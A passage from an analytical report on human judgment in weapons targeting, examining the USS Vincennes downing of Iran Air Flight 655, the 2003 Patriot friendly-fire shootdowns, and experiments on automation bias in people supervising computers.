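| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the aircraft may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
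| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain orders the missiles fired; they hit at 8 miles and 13,500 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, decided what kind of target to attack (aircraft threatening his ships) and when to fire. His crew singled out this aircraft and identified it. The investigation describes no separate estimate of harm to others. That harm would have been close to nothing if the aircraft had been a fighter over the sea, so judging it depended entirely on the identification. Rogers then turned the firing key himself. The ship's Phalanx gun was working and in automatic mode, but with a hold on firing. By contrast, some Army crews with Patriot missiles in 2003 supervised a system that could fire by itself.

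### The code and the altitude

A transponder answers radio queries with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. The Airbus sent Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight, but the identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

The supervisor had probably seen a real signal from another aircraft. When he selected an aircraft on his console to query it, a separate device listened for replies from a particular distance, but this listening zone did not move with the aircraft. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew towards the ship, and atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. The computer was right in that the main Aegis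 record never attached a Mode II code to the airliner, but the device beside the supervisor did show him one.

The altitude error is harder to explain. As the aircraft came within 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who kept the senior officers informed over an internal voice circuit, reported that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His console would have shown it climbing. After the attack, the ship reported to its superiors that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Aegis had recorded it above 12,000 feet, climbing at about 380 knots. Fogarty traced one operator's memory of 7,800 feet to a reading 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when the wreckage was falling into the sea.

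### Stress, expectation or a recycled number

With advice from a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, Fogarty suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment" may have played a major part in the gap. Once the coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, he may have unconsciously made the evidence fit an attack. Recent experience would have encouraged this, because in the previous month American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the coordinator confused altitude with distance, which really was falling, or read out distances that others took for altitudes.

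Five psychologists testified to a House committee that October. Squires (1988) reported in *Peril for Pilots* that one of them, Richard Nisbett, said people under stress may treat other people's judgments as fact. This fits the behaviour of the officer who advised Rogers on air defence. He passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console in front of him, and explained that he had "no reason to doubt" colleagues he knew to be reliable. Another witness, Richard Pew, warned of the opposite danger, automation bias, in which people trust a computer too much. Experimenters have since studied it at length, but the officer on Vincennes trusted a colleague over the computer.

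The stress explanation has weaknesses. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, pointed out that the psychologists had relied on Fogarty's report, so their testimony did not confirm it independently. She also cited a draft by the medical team, quoted in Rogers's memoir, that called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would misperceive the same data in the same way. But they need not all have misread a display. The coordinator's reports went out over a shared circuit, and Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the others had reached their conclusions independently. Some may have heard the reports and later remembered seeing the data themselves.

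Rogers had another explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined it. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, entered the same aircraft on the ships' shared data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two entries and adopted 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft, which was descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. On this account, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed in that number, and the crew heard about the A-6's descent.

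The official timeline provides some evidence for this. It shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet. But the number dropped out of the system forty seconds later, and Crowe placed the coordinator's first report of a descent after 10:23:45. The mix-up could explain why some of the crew remembered a descent at around 20 miles, but it is a poor explanation for the coordinator's later reports, which came just before Rogers fired.

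Both accounts involve a poor display. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, so he or his advisers had to look down at a small readout that listed altitude among about ten other items. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and also a listening zone that follows the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted a label saying "ascending" or "descending", and some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

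### Did the captain have information, time and the power to refuse?

The correct information was on board, but much of what reached Rogers was wrong. He was watching the gunboats on his screen and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft, because he thought his operators read the altitude display better than he did. The timetable was not enough to identify the aircraft, since the flight had left 27 minutes late, and nobody could identify it by eye in time.

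Rogers also took the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, though it was weak evidence. The ship sent some warnings on a military frequency, addressed to an "Iranian F-14". On the civilian distress frequency it called an "unknown aircraft", and Fogarty found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening, but Crowe called the failure to respond negligent. A separate inquiry by ICAO (1989), the United Nations aviation agency, found that the airliner's crew was properly qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly.

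Rogers made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat, and Crist estimated that he had less than a minute to make the final choice. During those minutes, the ship turned to aim its working gun, so sharply that books and equipment fell around the crew.

But earlier human decisions had helped create this shortage of time. Vincennes had pursued the gunboats to one mile from the centreline of a civilian air route. According to Roberts, the ship was also in Iranian territorial waters. Iran argued at the International Court of Justice that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace. Crowe defended the ship's conduct and blamed Iran for starting the fight at sea and letting an airliner fly into it. Whoever was to blame, a commander who takes a ship into such a place also decides how long the crew will have to identify an aircraft.

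Rogers had real power to refuse, because his superior had agreed that he could fire but had not ordered him to. He used that discretion by waiting at 20 miles, but refusing again would have meant accepting what he believed was a serious risk to his crew. The superior added little judgment beyond telling the ship to warn the aircraft first, because he had no usable live data link and could not check what Vincennes told him.

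People on USS Sides, about 18 miles away, assessed the aircraft more accurately. Two of them said they had recognised the track as a regular Iranian passenger flight and told a senior officer on their ship, though he did not recall hearing it. Their captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship, so he had less to lose by being wrong. They also gave these accounts after learning how the episode had ended. Still, the accounts suggest that people could interpret the available data correctly when they were under less pressure.

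### Would a machine have held fire?

The case gives supporters of automation a strong argument. Humans who judge targets themselves also kill the wrong people, and here the crew believed a false account despite having accurate data. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's command system had been his only source of information. A computer would not have feared the gunboats or confused altitude with distance.

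The usual reply is that the errors arose where people had to read machine displays in a hurry, so the case is weak evidence about human judgment without machines. Rogers never saw the Airbus and acted on what people told him about numbers on screens. Better screens might have prevented the mistake while leaving the decision with him. This reply is good but doesn't fully answer the argument, because a system that fired by itself wouldn't need anyone to read its displays.

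A stronger objection is that a computer can track an aircraft accurately without identifying it. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". He also thought the mistakes about the code and the altitude had probably not changed the outcome, because the crew would still have faced an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield, flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. Crist disagreed about the altitude, writing that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

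If Crowe was right, an automated system's decision would have depended on the rule that people had programmed. A computer with perfect data would have shot down Flight 655 if the rule was to fire at any unidentified aircraft that flew directly at the ship, ignored warnings and came within ten miles. A rule to hold fire while an aircraft was climbing would have spared the flight, but might also have let an attacker through. Crowe pointed out that an aircraft could have attacked even from 13,000 feet and nine miles away.

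The most important choice may have been what to assume when in doubt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never got the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. The crew had labelled it an assumed enemy within a minute of take-off, and from then on someone had to prove that it was harmless. A programmer would face the same choice, with more time but without knowing the particular aircraft.

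### What a person adds

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, defends human judgment but starts with his own failure in a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software that combines sensor feeds and flags contradictions might have changed the outcome. Such software could also have helped on the Vincennes by warning the air defence officer that the reported descent contradicted the radar.

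Ramos nevertheless wants machines to inform the decision and not make it. He argues that soldiers in ground combat have to infer intentions from context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he says pattern-matching software does not understand the difference. He had every advantage in the battle he describes and still misjudged the situation, so it does little to support his argument, which rests on his view of what software cannot do.

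Ramos makes an exception for uncluttered settings such as high altitude, the open ocean and "structured airspace", where he thinks autonomous weapons may work. Flight 655 is a reason for caution about that exception. The radar tracked the airliner easily, but a dozen civilian routes crossed the southern Gulf, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes flew along such routes and used the same type of transponder code as airliners. It was hard to work out what the aircraft was and what its pilot intended, and Ramos wants to leave that kind of judgment to people.

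Ramos also recalls telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. One of the main reasons for requiring a human decision is to have someone to hold accountable, but a human decision does not guarantee that anyone will be. Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against anyone involved in shooting down the airliner. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air defence officer for failing to check what he told his captain, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

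## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: crews supervising an automatic system

The Vincennes crew misread an aircraft that the computer had tracked correctly, but in two shootdowns during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, soldiers relied on computer reports that were wrong. US Army Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British Tornado bomber on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April, killing three airmen. In both cases, the software reported an incoming enemy missile while trained crews were supervising it.

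### What automatic mode left to the operators

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van in which two soldiers watch the screens and direct the fighting. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. In automatic mode, the system fires without waiting for authorisation, but an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley, who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, considers that reasonable for a nuclear war but wrong for Patriot, which operates in lower, more crowded airspace where objects are harder to tell apart. He complains that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points",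 places where an operator can influence an engagement under way. An example would be a pause in which the software prompts an operator to confirm what an object is. Without such points, operators mostly choose the mode beforehand and then watch for a reason to stop the system.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) distinguishes between sharing control and trading it. People and computers share control when they handle different parts of a task at the same time, and trade it when one takes over from the other. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic against a ballistic missile is trading control, and then has to know when to take it back.

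When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage every step. Soldiers told stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the system after the war. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about this reliance on automatic mode, but he says he "got nowhere". A specialist who helped investigate the 2003 shootdowns later told him he had predicted everything in the paper.

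According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, the Patriot batteries' job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. Commanders had therefore limited the targets to missiles, but keeping to that limit depended on whether the software could tell a missile from an aircraft.

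### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just started its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They queried the object by radio and got no reply. A Patriot missile then hit the aircraft and killed both men on board.

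The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the shootdown. Patriot's software recognised missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were based on the many types in use worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. People had therefore influenced the identification long before the flight, by choosing criteria that were too broad.

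The Tornado also sent no reply identifying it as friendly. Coalition aircraft carried IFF ("identification friend or foe") transponders, which could reply with an encrypted code, Mode 4, or an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches, and ground crew had tested the equipment before take-off. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry held that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although having them would have helped little if a power failure had disabled Mode 1 as well.

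The crew had almost no other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of air traffic, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. The planners had also set the return route without taking the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

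Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry estimated about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. One figure may be the time available and the other the time the crew used, though neither source explains the difference. The inquiry added that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But soldiers who believe a missile is coming at them have a strong reason not to wait, and the Army had trained these crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

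It is also unclear which mode the battery was in. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, which would mean a soldier authorised the shot. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, which would mean the system fired and nobody stopped it. The mode makes little difference to how much judgment the crew could use, though it matters a great deal to whether a person was "in the loop". Either way, the crew had a symbol, an unanswered query and at most a minute. They had the formal power to hold fire, but their training discouraged it.

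Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, doubted the official account. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he inferred from the British summary that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so investigators could not know for certain what the operators saw or whether they had queried the Tornado properly. He based this largely on the summary not mentioning a recorder, and the inquiry did find that the battery's Mode 4 equipment was working throughout. His objection about speed is harder to answer. He said the only anti-radiation missile in the area flew at about twice the speed of sound, covering some 120,000 feet in a minute. A Tornado flying below the speed of sound would cover less than half that distance, and a broad description of the flight path does not explain why the software failed to rule it out on speed alone.

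### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, but left the system in automatic mode. What happened when the radar reported a target then depended on two settings:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | The system waits for an operator to authorise the shot |
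| Automatic | Nothing fires | The system fires unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk passed near Karbala, where Patriots were protecting American troops advancing on Baghdad. UPI (2003) reported that one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White, had written in his last email home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his main concerns.

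*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) describes the investigation summary released by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command centre, which marked the object as an Iraqi missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. With each report, the operators at all three sites became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

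According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare and expected a decision about firing to come later. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, killing White.

The tactical director's order was rough direction, but he did not intend its effect. A commander who sends a drone to look for tanks knows that an attack will follow, but not which tank it will hit. The tactical director had a particular object in mind, the supposed missile, but didn't know that he was ordering an attack on it. He mentioned only the condition of the launchers, but his order had the effect of a command to fire because the system had been set to automatic mode in someone else's van. In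 semi-automatic mode, an operator would still have made the final decision after the same order.

Commanders had made the first of the six targeting decisions in advance, by assigning the batteries to stop ballistic missiles. They had also decided where the batteries stood, while the order set the timing. The software selected and identified the object, and people at three sites passed that identification on. Nobody seems to have estimated the harm to others, a question that would hardly have arisen with a real missile. The tactical director made the decision to go ahead without realising he had done so. He did not know the mode, which was the most important piece of information, so he could not use whatever power he had to hold back.

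The standby rule helped to cause this mistake, although commanders had introduced it to give people more control. It required someone to ready a launcher before every launch, but readying a launcher does not sound like consent to fire and was not tied to any particular target. A second look had to come before the order, and the tactical director evidently expected to take it afterwards.

Central Command's summary and Hawley give different accounts of the software's error. According to the summary, the batteries detected White's aircraft and misidentified it as a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference caused the radar to report a missile where there was none. In his account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. He doubts that the crew knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft. If he is right, the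 seeker selected White's aircraft after launch, and neither a person nor the battery's software ever did.

Hawley's version is more convincing. His team read the boards' reports, some of them classified, while the public summary does not explain why the batteries made the error. His account of the order also fits the wording quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. There, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two missiles followed. The Washington Post paraphrased this as an order to launch. Robert Riggs, a journalist who travelled with a Patriot unit, gave independent evidence of false tracks. The Register reports that he described operators wondering whether targets were real, and a contractor's technician running into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

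If interference caused the false track, the agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the same interference could have produced a false track on both. The people at the three sites then treated one another's reports as confirmation, much as some of the Vincennes crew may have done.

### What the investigators found

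British and American investigators worked in parallel on the Tornado shootdown and shared information, but their public findings differ in emphasis. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) gives the American military's conclusion. The Defense Science Board examined both shootdowns together with a third incident, in which an American F-16 pilot who believed an enemy radar had targeted him fired at a Patriot battery and damaged its radar.

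| | British inquiry (Tornado) | Central Command (Tornado) | Defense Science Board (all incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, and the battery lacked Mode 1 codes | A failure in the Tornado's equipment led to the misidentification | Mode 4 performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises |
| Software and rules | The missile description was too broad and the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft | The crew followed existing procedures and rules | A largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks but not this war |
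| Crew | They followed the rules, but had not trained to spot false alarms | They were not negligent | They had learned to trust the software |
| Communications | The battery's isolation contributed | No finding reported | A battery could be "very much alone" |

The American account of the Tornado starts with the fault in the aircraft. The British inquiry accepts that fault but lists others, most of which concern Patriot and how the Army used it. The Defense Science Board, although an American body, comes closer to the British view. It was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed Mode 4 after so many poor results in exercises. Since commanders knew that friendly aircraft sometimes failed to answer, they should not have given so much weight to a missing reply.

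US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. The board judged eight of these successes and the ninth a probable success, and it called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Eleven engagements are too few to establish a reliable error rate, but errors were likely partly because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major fighting, while nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas Patriot protected.

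If the software had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so more than four in five alarms would have been false. With one mistake in ten thousand sorties, there would have been about four false alarms and nine true ones. These error rates are invented, and many sorties never came near a battery while others passed several. Still, the example shows how a crew could be right to trust the software in a heavy missile attack but wrong to trust it over Iraq. If 500 missiles arrived while only 100 friendly aircraft were flying, even the less accurate version would hardly ever raise a false alarm.

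Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot's software misclassified objects. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but no test checked whether operators could. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills", and said the system was too lethal for crews with so little preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

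Hawley describes the crews' behaviour as automation bias, but he puts most of the responsibility on the Army, which had taught them to trust the machine. A better-informed soldier would have known to ask whether an alarm was false, and might have known how to check. The lack of time in the van made the problem worse, but the Army's own tests had revealed the fault years earlier, and it could have told its crews.

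### Could people have had more control?

The Defense Science Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", with changes to the software, displays and training. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without slowing the process much. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried about changes that would slow future operations, and pointed out that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives.

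Spring's concern is reasonable for ballistic missiles. Hawley himself thinks engaging them is too complex and too fast for people to take a direct part in every step. If many missiles arrive at once, operators who check each one may let some through. Yet in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) also want soldiers to be "the ultimate decision makers" about firing, and write that simply accepting the machine's recommendation does not count as deciding.

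Hawley and Mares describe a "Catch-22" in which designers automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then keep a person there to overrule the machine when it is wrong. The operator has to notice an error that the software has missed, often within seconds and after many hours in which nothing happened. The general who commissioned Hawley's research described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says it is unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system.

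His answer is to use automation "prudently", with crews who have learned from experience when to trust it. This moves much of the human judgment earlier, to when commanders choose a mode to suit the conditions and programmers decide what should count as a missile. Before the 2003 war, commanders could have considered how many friendly aircraft would be flying over each battery, with more than ten seconds to decide. Doing so would not have caught every false track, but it might have led them to restrict automatic fire from the start.

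Hawley reports that the Army had for about 20 years required "positive human control" of systems such as Patriot, but nobody had clearly defined the term. He compares this requirement with the later policy on autonomous weapons, and cites a law on strategic missile defence that demanded an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". In his experience, the Army's requirement had little effect on how engineers designed air defences or how crews used them. Officials said a system met it even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. This is discouraging because the present standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is just as open to interpretation. However, the present directive adds detailed requirements on testing, training and displays, and the failures of 2003 were largely in those areas.

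### Who was to blame?

Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case and disciplined nobody. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to do so.

Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. He accused the board of hindsight bias, since its members knew how the episode had ended, and argued that both crews had acted as their training and commanders had taught them. The timing supports him. NBC News reports that, according to White's father, his son saw the missiles launch less than ten seconds before they destroyed his plane. In that time the tactical director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, conclude that the missile on his screen was not real, and get someone to abort.

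The order itself is more open to criticism. Central Command found that soldiers had broken the procedures for bringing a battery to launch status, though its summary did not say how. If one of those procedures would have revealed that the battery was in automatic mode, the tactical director may bear some blame for skipping it. Central Command concluded that "no disciplinary action was warranted", so the recommended reprimand was apparently never issued. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

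In an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) gives a more general reason not to concentrate on the crew. Investigators who trace an accident back through a chain of events tend to stop at an operator, because it is hard to find a single event that caused the operator's decision. McCarthy instead asks what made the decision seem sensible at the time, including the system's design and the organisation's habits.

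This approach can direct attention to people who had better opportunities to prevent the three deaths, although critics could object that it leaves nobody accountable for them. The developers and commanders responsible for Patriot had test results, years to act on them, and the authority to change the software or the training. They meet the tests of information, time and practical power far better than a soldier in a van or an officer in a command centre during an alarm. The published findings criticise their decisions in general terms but do not hold any of them individually responsible.

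### What changed, and whether it lasted

The first response came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote about them in 2017.

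Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), it blocks automatic launches much as standby did, but operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. This directly addresses the confusion of 2 April, because the operator now consents to firing at a particular track, but it does not help the operator determine whether that track is real.

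The Army also concluded that two people in a van were no longer enough, and added a coordination centre to the battalion command post, similar in concept to the one on the Navy's Aegis cruisers. It tested the centre in 2006 together with new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. The formal request to release the software nevertheless stated that all was well and mostly ignored these problems.

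Training improved least. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications, which Hawley considers important progress. His team also showed the Army a new course built around practice on difficult cases. Units bought some of the equipment for it, but the Army did not reorganise its teaching to match. Soldiers kept moving to other posts before they became experts. By 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester had warned that Patriot needed more expertise than the Army's training standard provided, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

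Kuwaiti forces accidentally shot down three American F-15s in March 2026, but early accounts disagreed on whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter had hit them, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

### Would the Navy's approach have worked better?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It describes the Army's approach as a "bias towards the system" and the Navy's as a "bias towards the human". It argues that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and that their training, procedures and doctrine can make automation bias more or less likely. It recommends that organisations review these policies regularly and update them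 as the technology changes.

Hawley and Mares recount that after the Vincennes disaster, the Navy spent more than ten years researching how crews make decisions. It concluded that operators need deep technical and tactical knowledge to understand what their displays mean, and that they should practise adapting to unfamiliar situations, both individually and as a team. The Army's boards reached similar conclusions after 2003, but the Army did less to act on them.

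The comparison cannot show that culture alone made the difference. A cruiser and a Patriot battery have different sensors, crews and duties, and a battery whose communications equipment is still in transit would struggle under any doctrine. Favouring human judgment also has dangers. Kahn and colleagues include an Aegis case in which bias against automation did harm, and they warn that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress, even in organisations that guard against automation bias.

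A friendly-fire shootdown happened the month after they published. On 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to a carrier in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. New Lines Magazine reports that the ship had misidentified the jet as a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, and that both people on board ejected safely. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, the confusion began before take-off. The responsible commander had not fully approved the air defence plan, and it had not reached every unit. The data link shared by the ships and aircraft then failed for about three hours that evening. Commanders had also reassigned strike aircraft to defend against Houthi drones and missiles, which so surprised the Gettysburg's captain that he called his superiors to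 object.

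## Experiments on whether people correct a machine that is wrong

The Patriot shootdowns show that trained soldiers can follow a machine that is wrong, but not how often. When a crew spots a false alarm and holds fire, there is no accident to investigate, so such successes are easy to overlook. Experimenters can count both the errors people catch and the errors they follow, because they plant the errors themselves and know the right answers.

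Someone who checks a machine can fail in three ways: by missing what the machine misses, by following it when it is wrong, or by rejecting it when it is right. Psychologists call the first two errors of omission and commission, and both are forms of automation bias. The third is algorithm aversion. A remedy for one may not reduce the others.

### What a reviewer's approval is worth

In a hypothetical case, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and two officers each review the whole list. One catches 70 per cent of the errors and lets 30 wrong targets through, while the other catches 10 per cent and lets 90 through. Both officers are "in the loop", since in each case a person has approved every strike that goes ahead.

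The example suggests a way to measure judgment, which is to ask how often review changes the outcome when the machine is wrong. By this measure the first officer has a correction rate of 70 per cent and the second a rate of 10 per cent. The correction rate is not enough by itself, because an officer could reach 100 per cent by rejecting the entire list. It has to be compared with how often the officer rejects targets that are right. Suppose the officers do the following:

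| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected | 70 of 100 (70%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Correct targets rejected | 45 of 900 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Targets approved | 885 | 900 |
| Wrong targets among those approved | 30 (3.4%) | 90 (10%) |
| Difference between the two rejection rates | 65 points | 0 points |

The second officer rejects right and wrong targets at the same rate, so she could have done as well by rejecting one target in ten at random. One in ten of the targets she approves is wrong, the same proportion as on the original list, though her 100 rejections may make her look conscientious.

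The two officers approve almost the same number of targets, so we can learn little about their judgment from their approval rates. An officer who approves 99 per cent of a list may be approving a bad list without checking it, or carefully checking a very good one.

This measure requires knowing which targets were wrong, and in a war people may never agree on that. It also works better for checking a target's identity than for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, where there is no established correct answer. But an armed force could estimate its reviewers' correction rate in exercises by adding known errors to the target list.

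### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the later work builds on experiments from the 1990s in which students flew a simulated aircraft. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had a computer to monitor the flight with students who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on course while they watched a map and several gauges. Whenever the aircraft passed a marker or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the right button. For half the students, a computer announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the computer could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were. Of the 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

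Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the computer failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, a correction rate of about 35 per cent, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, these students thought 82 per cent of the computer's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors, but general doubts about the computer did not reliably lead students to check a particular instruction.

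Skitka's figures show that students without the computer outperformed those with it, but only on the events that the computer missed. The abstract of the 1999 paper leaves out this limit. Over all 100 events, students with the computer responded correctly to about 89 and the others to about 84, because its advice was usually right. An armed force that looked only at overall accuracy would correctly conclude that the computer had helped, but could easily overlook that its people had become worse at catching the computer's errors.

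### Redirecting a missile in flight

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a decision closer to targeting. The US Navy was developing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight, and needed to know how much a computer should help them choose which missile to send to a new target.

Sixty-four engineering students each chose among three possible missiles using a printed table of missiles and targets. They did this once with symbols ranking the missiles and once without. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because they had received intelligence that the computer could not take into account. A human reviewer should be well placed to catch this kind of error, which came from missing information rather than a malfunction.

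The students decided faster with the ranking, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. This is fairly weak evidence of automation bias, because each student made only two decisions and different students saw the right and wrong rankings. The extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder, even for someone with no ranking to follow.

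Cummings and Guerlain called the results ambiguous and chose a cautious design for the next prototype. It would list every missile that could reach the target but would not recommend one. The operator would have to choose, which would probably take longer.

### Reversing a decision to kill

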